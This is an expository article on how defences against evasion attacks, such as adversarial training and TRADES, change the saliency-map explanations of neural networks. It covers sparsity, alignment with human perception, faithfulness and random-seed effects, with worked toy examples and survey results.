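# How defences against evasion attacks change a neural network's explanations

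## Evasion attacks, defences against them, and explanations

An evasion attack is a small change to an input at test time, chosen to make a trained model give a wrong output. The usual example is a photograph that looks unaltered to a person but that a neural network misclassifies. Malware detectors and networks that classify graphs are also vulnerable. A defence is any change to the network, its training or its input that makes these attacks harder. Here, an explanation shows which parts of one input mattered to one prediction. For an image classifier, it is usually a saliency map, a picture in which brighter pixels are more important.

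Defences grew out of security research and explanations out of the wish to inspect opaque models, and researchers developed each without considering the other. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) call it surprising that adversarial training, still one of the most successful defences, also changes saliency maps, since its objective contains nothing about interpretability. Defending a network will therefore probably change its explanations even for predictions that stay the same, and anyone who does so will want to know whether the new explanations are better, worse, or different for some reason unrelated to the defence.

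### Classifiers and attacks

A classifier takes an input x, such as the list of an image's pixel values, and computes one score for each class. These scores, the logits z₁, …, z_C, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss L, usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

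An attacker adds a perturbation δ to x and must keep the size of δ below a budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures size by the largest change to any single feature, so an ℓ∞ budget allows a slight change to every pixel at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

In this example, a network classifies four-pixel images as cat or dog. The dog logit is always 0, and the cat logit is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₄ − 0.9. For the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3), the cat logit is 0.3 and the probability of cat is 0.574, so the network predicts cat. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lowers the three pixels with positive weights and raises the other, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2). The cat logit falls to −0.1, the probability of cat falls to 0.475, and the prediction becomes dog. Each pixel changes by only 0.1, but together the changes lower the logit by 0.4. With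 an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, the attacker can lower the logit by at most 0.23, which is too little to change the prediction. That would take an ℓ2 budget of about 0.13. A claim of robustness therefore has to include both the norm and the budget.

The direction of a change to the input matters more than its size. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that most networks in use tolerate a lot of random noise, but that an attacker can find, for virtually any input, some direction in which the decision boundary is very close.

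### Defences

The attack on the four-pixel image is an instance of the fast gradient sign method, which moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps. After each step it recomputes the gradient and, if the image has left the allowed region around the original, projects it back. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack inside the training objective:

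min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label, S is the set of allowed perturbations, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation attacks the current network and the outer minimisation trains it to withstand the attack. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights using the altered images and their correct labels. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, but when Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around individual test images, the losses it reached were close together. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

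*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which trains on the unaltered image and adds a penalty, with weight 1/λ, on the largest difference an attack can create between the network's outputs for the original and the altered image. Experimenters commonly measure that difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a distance-like measure between probability distributions, as *SORA* (2026) does. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, raising the weight from 1 to 6 increased robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.14% to 56.61% but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 88.64% to 84.92%.

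Robust accuracy, the share of inputs classified correctly under attack, also depends on the attack used. The TRADES network that scored 56.61% under PGD scored 81.24% under the Carlini–Wagner attack with the same ℓ∞ budget. For this reason, researchers now often use AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that AutoAttack exposed inflated robustness claims across the literature.

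Other defences work differently:

- Gradient regularisation adds to the loss a penalty on the size of the input gradient, the derivative of the loss or score with respect to each input feature.
- Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce the softened class probabilities of a first.
- Input quantisation rounds feature values to a few levels, so that many tiny changes vanish.
- Input denoising filters the image before it reaches the network.
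- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer, which gives a probabilistic guarantee.

Some defences achieve only gradient masking: they make gradients useless to an attacker and leave the decisions as fragile as before.

### Ways of explaining a prediction

The simplest feature attribution is the vanilla gradient. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, write it as

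VG(x) = ∇ₓ f(x)

where f is the logit of the predicted class. To draw a saliency map one commonly takes absolute values. For the four-pixel image the vanilla gradient is (2, −1, 0.5, 0.5), so the first pixel counts as the most important.

Gradient attacks and gradient explanations use the same gradient. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) observe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that reversing the sign of the gradient that explains a prediction gives the most effective local direction for changing that prediction. A defence that makes gradient attacks less effective is therefore likely to alter the gradient that the explanation displays.

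Gradients have a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that could have mattered. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline u, often a black image, to the input:

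IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − uᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(u + α(x − u))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the function. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline, a property called completeness. For the cat image and a black baseline, the attributions are (1.2, −0.4, 0.25, 0.15). They sum to 1.2, the difference between the image's score of 0.3 and the baseline's score of −0.9.

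Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale, producing a heatmap of image regions. It weights the feature maps of an image network's last convolutional layer using the gradients that flow into that layer. LIME perturbs the input many times and fits a simple, usually linear, model to the network's outputs near that input. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over all orders (in practice over a sample). Explainers for graph networks, of which GNNExplainer is the best known, return an explanation subgraph, which consists of the nodes, edges and node features that they identify as important to the prediction.

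These methods can disagree about the same function. For example, take min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers. At the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole result to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. A comparison of networks before and after a defence therefore has to use the same explainer for both.

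### Four reasons why an explanation may change

If the same explanation method gives different maps for a defended and an undefended network, given the same image and predicted class, the defended network may well rely on other features. Adversarial training changes the representations that a network learns, and *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that the new features are often easier for people to interpret in images but not in every other kind of data. Comparing the two maps is not enough to confirm that the networks rely on different features. An experimenter has to overwrite the input features that each map highlights, run both networks on the altered images, and compare how far each network's probability for the predicted class falls.

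The gradients may have changed while the decisions did not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change each logit's gradient to almost anything. The probabilities stay the same because the softmax cancels the added function. In the four-pixel network, adding 3x₄ to both logits turns the vanilla gradient for cat into (2, −1, 0.5, 3.5). The fourth pixel now looks the most important, but the probability of cat is still 0.574. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses this method to alter a Grad-CAM heatmap radically without changing the network's output probabilities.

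Both demonstrations were constructed deliberately, and neither shows that a defence produces such a shift. But cross-entropy depends only on the probabilities, so it does not prevent one, and a shift could affect the many studies that explain logits. Explaining the log-probability or the difference between two logits controls for this, because the common shift cancels. This does not cover every case, because a function can have fine ripples that greatly change its slope but barely change its value. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore also recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy, not only in the logit, in tests that delete pixels.

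Quantisation and denoising defences alter the input itself. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) isolated the effect of changing the input on explanations, using two networks for handwritten digits. Kindermans and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel of the second network's input and adjusted its first-layer biases to compensate, so that the two networks had the same weights, predictions and raw gradients. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline still gave different maps. The same operation on the cat image changes the attributions from (1.2, −0.4, 0.25, 0.15) to (−0.8, 0.6, −0.25, −0.35), reversing every sign while the decision stays the same. Using the darkest pixel value as the baseline made the maps match, but this failed when Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. A fair comparison of defended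 and undefended networks gives both the same processed image and processes the baseline in the same way.

The last possibility is that retraining with another random seed, without any defence, would have changed the map too. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) trained identical architectures repeatedly, varying only such things as the seed or the order of the training data. They then tested whether a simple classifier could identify which of two networks an explanation came from. On their scale, 1 means that the classifier does no better than chance and 0 that it is always right. Networks for chest X-rays scored about 0.33 with SHAP, and a network that recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy scored 0. Slight but consistent differences are enough for the classifier to identify a network, so a score of 0 does not mean that the maps highlight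 different regions.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, used a more direct measure, the share of top-ranked features that two networks have in common on inputs where they predict the same class. They trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, new starting weights generally reduced the overlap more than a new data order or new dropout (randomly switching off units during training). The effects of these sources differed less on images, but the image networks also had a different architecture, so the data may not be the cause.

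Given these results, a comparison needs several defended and several undefended networks, each trained with its own seed. A defence has changed the explanation only if maps differ more between the two groups than among the undefended networks. The comparison should also use only inputs on which the networks agree. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) applies this restriction to fine-tuned language models, and Bhusal and colleagues averaged their measures over 1,000 test images that all three of their network variants classified correctly.

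Explainers that rely on sampling have their own random seed. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) stresses that Kernel SHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values, can return different attributions for the same network and input, so an experimenter has to vary the training seed and the explainer seed separately. The training seed may well matter more. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), feature importance for models of online courses varied much more across five model seeds than across five explainer seeds. Varying the training seed also takes more computation, because each new seed requires training another network, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

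### Four properties of an explanation

If a defence does change a network's explanations, they can improve in at least four respects: sparsity, perceptual alignment, faithfulness and stability. A sparse explanation concentrates on few features. A perceptually aligned one resembles the object or evidence that people see in the input. A faithful one highlights the features that the model's output depends on. An explanation is stable on the input side if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same, and stable on the output side if it changes little relative to the change in the model's output scores. Lunk and colleagues describe the maps of adversarially trained networks as sparse, perceptually aligned "and hence more interpretable", but sparsity and perceptual alignment alone don't establish that a map is more interpretable.

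Suppose a network is shown a photograph of a kingfisher above a river and labels it "kingfisher" with a probability of 0.93. The saliency map marks only thirty pixels, all along the beak, so it is very sparse and matches what a birdwatcher would point to. But painting over the beak lowers the probability only to 0.91, while painting over the water lowers it to 0.15. The network recognises kingfishers largely by the river, so the map is unfaithful. Brightening the original photograph imperceptibly barely changes the scores but moves the thirty marked pixels from the beak to the tail, so the map is also unstable relative to both the input and the output. A grainy map scattered over the water would look worse to the birdwatcher but describe this network more accurately.

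## Why adversarial training moves and narrows the explanation

Theory explains sparsity better than it explains the other three properties. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks tends to concentrate an explanation on fewer features, and a short calculation predicts this for linear models. It also tends to move the explanation to different features. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a classification problem that shows both effects and is simple enough to work through by hand.

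### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of a hundred other features follows a normal distribution with mean 0.2y and variance 1, so it has the same sign as y only 58% of the time.

Averaging the weak features cancels most of their noise. The average has mean 0.2y and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its sign is right 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature's. A classifier that weights all 101 features optimally is right 99.2% of the time. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the trained classifier relies heavily on the weak features.

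An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 can subtract 0.4y from every feature. This moves the mean of the average from 0.2y to −0.2y, and the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the average falls from 97.7% to 2.3%. The accuracy of the classifier that was right 99.2% of the time falls to 5.7%. But when the strong feature agrees with the label, it only moves from 1 to 0.6 (or from −1 to −0.6). It keeps its sign, so a classifier that uses only this feature is still right 95% of the time.

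Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier's accuracy under this attack is at most 19 times its error rate on unaltered inputs, so a classifier that is right 99% of the time without the attack is right at most 19% of the time under it. They also prove that adversarial training of a support vector machine, a kind of linear classifier, gives every weak feature a weight of zero.

The vanilla gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. For the averaging classifier, these are 0.01 at each weak feature and 0 at the strong one. After adversarial training, the only non-zero weight is at the strong feature. The explanation has moved to a feature that previously had zero weight and has narrowed from a hundred features to one, although the two classifiers agree on 93% of unaltered inputs.

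### Why an ℓ∞ attack favours sparse weights

Suppose a linear model computes the score f(x) = w·x + b and predicts the sign of the score. The margin y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w₁δ₁ + … + w_dδ_d). Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε, and the most damaging choice is δᵢ = −ε y sign(wᵢ). This lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ| for each feature, so the worst margin is

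y f(x) − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + … + |w_d|

The four-pixel cat classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5, 0.5). Their ℓ1 norm is 4, so a budget of 0.1 lowered the logit by 0.4.

Adversarial training of a linear model is therefore ordinary training with every margin reduced by ε‖w‖₁. Each unit of weight on a feature adds E[y xᵢ] to the margin on average, and the attack subtracts ε, however small the weight. In the toy problem, a unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.2 and the attack subtracts 0.4, so the best weight is zero. A unit on the strong feature adds 0.9, and the attack subtracts the same 0.4.

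An ℓ2 attack has a different effect. The most damaging perturbation points directly against w and lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. If a model already has some weight elsewhere, a little weight on a new feature barely increases ‖w‖₂, because the small weight is squared, so spreading weight over many features adds little to the margin lost. In the toy problem, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.1 can use all of it on the strong feature and flip its sign every time, which reduces the accuracy of the classifier that depends on that feature to zero. The averaging classifier, which has the broad explanation, is more robust to this attack. Its ℓ2 norm is only 0.1, so its margin falls by 0.11 and it is still right 81.6% of the time.

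Tsipras and colleagues tested the ℓ∞ prediction on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens. With an attack budget of 0.2, on pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial training reduced ‖w‖₁ from 41.08 to 13.69 and raised test accuracy under attack from 14.95% to 74.65%. They list a lower accuracy, 70.05%, for the same classifier on unaltered test images. One of these figures is probably wrong, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack should not exceed accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained classifier put weight only on pixels whose correlation with the label exceeded a threshold, so its norm did not fall just because every weight shrank. An ordinary classifier given only a few of the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one, despite not being trained on attacked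 images, which is good evidence that the choice of features produces the robustness.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, examined how the weights change during training. Their theorem covers one-layer networks with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. They centre each feature so that its averages in the two classes are opposite numbers, and call aᵢ = E[y xᵢ] its strength. They then consider a group S of features that are independent of all the others once the label is known. If every weight in S is zero, a training step on an attacked example moves each weight, on average, in the direction of its feature's strength. Once some weight in S is non-zero,

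average growth of the weights in S ≤ ḡ′ (a_S − ε)

Here ḡ′ is the average slope of the loss, and a_S is the weighted average strength of the features in the group, where a feature's strength counts as negative if its weight has the wrong sign. If a_S is below ε, the group's weights shrink towards zero. This happens to the weak features of the toy problem, for which a_S is 0.2 and ε is 0.4.

The theorem explains why weak features lose their weights in adversarial training and keep them in ordinary training, where ε is zero. But it describes only a single step, so it doesn't establish where training ends, and it gives only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the weights of strong features grow. For these networks, Chalasani and colleagues also show that integrated gradients divide the change in output among the features in proportion to wᵢ(xᵢ − uᵢ), where u is the baseline. Features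 with zero weight therefore get no attribution, so sparse weights produce sparse explanations.

### Where the argument weakens for deep networks

In a deep network a pixel has no weight of its own, and the gradient differs from one image to the next. For a small budget ε, an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss's input gradient, so adversarial training still penalises an ℓ1 norm. But a network can lower that norm by shrinking every entry of the gradient in proportion, which leaves the map as spread out as before. It can also become so confident on its training images that the loss is nearly flat, regardless of the logits' gradients. The approximation also gets worse as the budget grows, because the gradient changes within the region the attacker can reach.

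Lunk and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the amount of data and the number of hidden units grow while the budget and a penalty on the weights shrink to zero at matched rates. They proved that, in the limit, the best networks have the lowest possible loss on unaltered data and that, among all classifiers with that loss, they have the smallest sum of the gradient's average ℓ1 norm and a measure of the function's complexity. When several classifiers achieve this loss, adversarial training therefore selects one whose gradients have a small ℓ1 norm, and such gradients tend to be sparse.

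This does not cover the toy problem, in which the budget is twice the mean of the weak features and training gives up accuracy to gain robustness. The theorem also applies to networks that almost exactly minimise the objective, but does not show that ordinary optimisers find them. The objective is close to that of adversarial training but not generally identical. So for deep networks used in practice, the evidence that adversarial training makes explanations sparser still comes mainly from measurements.

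### Measured sparsity

Most of these measurements use the Gini index, which economists developed to measure inequality of income. To compute it for a map, take the absolute values of the d attributions and sort them from smallest to largest, v₍₁₎ to v₍d₎. Then

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (v₍ₖ₎ / ‖v‖₁) × (d − k + ½) / d

The index is 0 if all features have equal attributions and 1 − 1/d if one feature has all the attribution. In the toy problem, adversarial training raises the index from 0.01 to 0.99. The index is 0.31 for the vanilla gradient of the four-pixel network. Multiplying a map by a constant leaves the index unchanged, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor does not raise it.

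Chalasani and colleagues compared adversarial training to an ℓ1 penalty on a model's weights, the traditional way to make a model sparse. They trained convolutional networks on three image datasets and logistic regression on two tabular datasets, one about mushrooms and one about spam email. The gains below are increases in the average Gini index of integrated gradients, relative to ordinary training, and the losses are drops in accuracy on unaltered data.

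| Dataset | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 weight penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (table) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (table) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

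On tabular data, where the theory applies, the weight penalty and adversarial training work about equally well. On images, the weight penalty does little and adversarial training does much more, so sparse weights are probably not what makes the maps of deep networks sparse. The choice of explainer does not explain the sparsity either, because adversarial training also raised the index with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to SHAP for neural networks, by 0.06 on MNIST and 0.08 on Fashion-MNIST.

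The gains on images look modest, partly because some of the maps were already sparse. Most of an MNIST image is black, and integrated gradients with a black baseline assign black pixels zero attribution however the network was trained. The CIFAR-10 attack was probably also weak. Chalasani and colleagues list its budget as 1.0, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, where experimenters commonly use 8. Bhusal and colleagues also report sparser maps after adversarial training.

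### Choosing the attack to shape the map

If the attack determines which norm of the gradient training penalises, then anyone who trains a network can choose an attack to get a particular kind of map. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, worked out how. In place of a fixed budget, their attacker pays a price h(δ) for each perturbation. For small perturbations, training then penalises the input gradient g by

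h*(g) = max over δ of (δ·g − h(δ))

which mathematicians call the Fenchel conjugate of h. An ordinary ℓ∞ budget corresponds to a price of zero within the budget and infinity outside it, and the formula gives back ε‖g‖₁. Gong and colleagues also limited the ℓ2 size of the change within each patch of the image. This penalises the sum of the lengths of the patches' gradients and favours maps made of a few whole patches over maps of scattered pixels. In a further variant, changes to a pixel are free up to a threshold and increasingly expensive beyond it. The resulting penalty, the elastic net, mixes the ℓ1 norm with the squared ℓ2 norm.

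The experiments used networks trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the large photo collection ImageNet. After ordinary training, the vanilla gradients had an average Gini index of 0.465, and the network's accuracy was 89.0%. Adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 raised the index to 0.567, 0.620 and 0.655, with accuracies of 90.5%, 84.1% and 78.9%. Training with the patch attack gave indices of only 0.49 to 0.53, as expected, because it does not encourage sparsity within a patch. The elastic net gave 0.54 to 0.62.

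Gong and colleagues also steered the saliency maps towards a target, the regions that experts had looked at in a collection of bird photographs. They directed the attack mainly at the pixels the experts had ignored. The overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze record rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, and accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

### Whether the network relies on different features

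Gradients can change while decisions stay the same, so the maps alone do not prove that a defended network relies on different features. Other experiments have tested how networks behave. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function of the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst perturbation the attacker can make. In the toy problem, x₁ is robust, and the average of the weak features is useful but non-robust.

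Ilyas and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks learn non-robust features from real photographs. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class, so an obvious photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. With target classes chosen at random, it reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version, all images from a class received the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to a wrong answer, and the new network still reached 43.7%. It must have learned from patterns in the perturbations that people can't see and that also occur in ordinary photographs.

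In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made training images that kept only what an adversarially trained network responds to. They started from an unrelated image and altered it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded much as it did to the original photograph. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images had good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them had good accuracy but almost no robustness. Adversarial training therefore seems to change what a network depends on, and the explanation changes with it.

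Researchers dispute how real non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), later work found that non-robust features do poorly in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and when a network is transferred to a new task. This matters little for explanations of supervised classifiers, because a pattern that is useless elsewhere can still determine a classifier's prediction, and a faithful map would have to include it.

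Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested the idea in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them. Thirty features had large values, representing robust features, and seventy had small values, representing non-robust ones. Adversarial training dropped exactly the seventy small features at each of four levels of input sparsity, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. This result is not very surprising, because the attack was several times larger than a typical small feature. The test is also limited because the network does not classify anything.

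In photographs, adversarial training seems to discard mostly fine detail. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the saliency maps of robust networks were sparser and followed the contours of objects. They also repainted images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in the style of paintings, which destroys texture but keeps the overall shape. The ordinary network still correctly classified 7.3% of the images it had classified correctly before repainting, compared with about 15% to 21% for robust networks. The difference was smaller on another collection, Caltech-256, at 16.8% against about 20% to 23%.

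Filtering made a much larger difference. When only the coarse, low-frequency content of Caltech-256 images was left, the ordinary network kept 15.8% of its correct answers and a robust one kept 71.1%. When only the fine, high-frequency content was left, the ordinary network kept 16.5% and the robust one 3.6%. Robust networks are usually less accurate, which alone might have produced these differences, so Zhang and Zhu also tested an ordinary network whose training they had stopped early to make its accuracy about as low. Its results were similar to the other ordinary network's, at 14.5% on coarse content and 17.6% on fine content. The kind of attack used in training also mattered. A network trained against small spatial distortions instead of changes to pixel values withstood PGD attacks only about as well as an ordinary network, although its saliency maps still looked quite different.

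Zhang and Zhu concluded that adversarial training makes networks rely less on texture and more on shape, but later work supports a more limited claim. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to training images also substantially reduces reliance on texture, so the shift is not specific to adversarial training. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) examined individual hidden neurons in robust networks and found neurons that detect low-level features, with no strong bias towards shape or texture.

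It is also doubtful that the supposed shift starts from a reliance on texture. Many earlier tests showed networks images with the shape of one class and the texture of another and recorded which class the networks chose. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed one cue at a time and found that ordinary convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Zhang and Zhu's experiments cannot easily separate local shape from texture. One experiment shuffled image patches, which preserves both. Their filtering results do suggest a shift from fine to coarse structure, which is probably the safer description.

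Adversarial training favours features that are hard for an attack to erase, and these can include coarse structure outside the object. In a photo of a kingfisher, for example, a broad stretch of river may be harder to erase than the bird's beak. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested twenty adversarially trained models on five datasets and found that they relied on backgrounds more than ordinary models did. Its theoretical analysis predicts that training against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks increases reliance on spurious features, which correlate with the label in the training data but are not part of the object. For ℓ∞ attacks, it predicts this only if the spurious features are larger in scale than the genuine ones.

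The narrowing applies to the input, and not necessarily to the inside of the network. Won, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding adversarial robustness of deep neural networks via decision reliance*, measured how much each neuron contributes to a decision. Robust networks spread their reliance over many more neurons than vulnerable ones, which relied mostly on a small set. This is compatible with sparse saliency maps, because many neurons can respond to the same few pixels. If every hidden neuron in the toy problem's network depended only on x₁, the saliency map would have one nonzero entry, but the decision would still depend on all the neurons. The training that makes the pixel map sparser could therefore make an explanation in terms of neurons broader.

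### Whether a sparser map leaves evidence out

A sparse saliency map may not show all the evidence a model uses. Suppose a linear model gives one pixel a weight of 1 and a hundred others a weight of 0.01 each. The map looks like a single bright pixel on black, but the hundred faint pixels together can change the score as much as the bright one. In the toy problem, however, the robust classifier gives the weak features exactly zero weight, so its map omits only features the classifier ignores. Real networks could resemble either case.

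Gong and colleagues used synthetic images in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image had one region that revealed the object's location and another with the details that distinguish the classes. When both regions counted as relevant, recall, the share of relevant pixels that the map marks, fell from 9.9% after ordinary training to 6.4% after ℓ∞ training. When only the distinguishing details counted, recall rose from 44.5% to 65.1%, and the share of marked pixels that were relevant rose from 16.2% to 30.8%. The sparser maps largely left out the region that revealed the location. This is an omission only if the robust network still used the location, which cannot be determined from these scores because they compare the map with the image and not with the network's behaviour.

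On ImageNette, sparser maps were not always better. Gong and colleagues scored the maps with DiffROAR, which compares how much predictive information is in the pixels a map ranks highest and lowest. The score rose from 1.81% after ordinary training to 2.95% after adversarial training with the smallest ℓ∞ budget, then fell to 1.97% with the largest, although sparsity, measured by the Gini index, kept rising.

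Adversarial training changes the network along with the map, whereas deleting a map's small entries makes it sparse without changing the network. In an example from Gong and colleagues, deleting them raised the Gini index from 0.42 to 0.72, but the edited map scored only 17% on a fidelity test that sets the network's own gradient map at 100%. The unedited gradient map of an adversarially trained network had an index of 0.70 and, by definition, scored 100%. Ilyas and colleagues had warned that explanation methods which force a map to look tidy hide features the network uses.

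A formal explanation guards against omission by including enough pixels to guarantee the prediction. If those pixels stay fixed, no change to the others within a stated range can alter the predicted class. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) compared two networks for handwritten digits, one of them adversarially trained, and found that the robust network tended to have smaller explanations. This suggests that robust networks really do need fewer pixels, though the result follows partly from the definition, because fewer pixels have to stay fixed when altering pixels is less able to change the prediction.

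## Whether the highlighted features match what people see

Tsipras and colleagues provided the first evidence that adversarial training makes explanations look more like the object in the image. They plotted the input gradient of the loss for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and a simplified version of ImageNet, only scaling and clipping the values. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object.

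Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a defended network's highlighted features resemble what people see because an attack budget allows only changes that people hardly notice. A network that learns to ignore those changes ignores some of what people ignore. This makes a resemblance likely but does not guarantee one, because a network could ignore every imperceptible change and still use the river in the background to recognise a kingfisher. Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments as exploratory and judged the resemblance by eye.

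### Alignment and the distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a way to measure the resemblance. For an image x and the score f of the predicted class, the alignment is

α(x) = |x · ∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂

This equals the length of the image vector times the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. It is largest when the saliency map is a copy of the image or of its negative.

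For a linear classifier with no constant term, the alignment equals the distance to the decision boundary. If the classifier predicts the sign of f(x) = w·x, its gradient is w everywhere, so the alignment is |w·x| / ‖w‖₂. To flip the prediction, a perturbation has to change the score by |w·x|. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r changes the score by at most r‖w‖₂, so the shortest one that flips the prediction also has length |w·x| / ‖w‖₂.

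The alignment no longer equals the distance to the decision boundary when the model has a constant term. For the four-pixel cat image, w·x is 1.2 and ‖w‖₂ is 2.35, so the alignment is 0.51. But the constant of −0.9 lowers the cat logit to 0.3, so the boundary is 0.13 away. The alignment also depends on how the image is encoded. Subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the constant to compensate lowers the alignment to 0.34, although the gradient and every decision stay the same.

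Etmann and colleagues show that each logit of a typical image network is the sum of x·∇f(x) and a remainder that comes from the network's biases. This remainder is similar to the constant term in the linear classifier. If it is small, the network behaves like the linear classifier, and robustness and alignment should rise together.

They tested this on 16 networks for MNIST digits and on a large network that they fine-tuned on ImageNet at seven strengths of gradient regularisation. On ImageNet, networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose at first and then levelled off at about the point where the median distance to the boundary reached 2.4. At the same point, the linear part fell from nearly all of the score difference between the top two classes to less than half. On ImageNet, the linear part grew with regularisation, from about 40% of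 the score difference to almost 100%.

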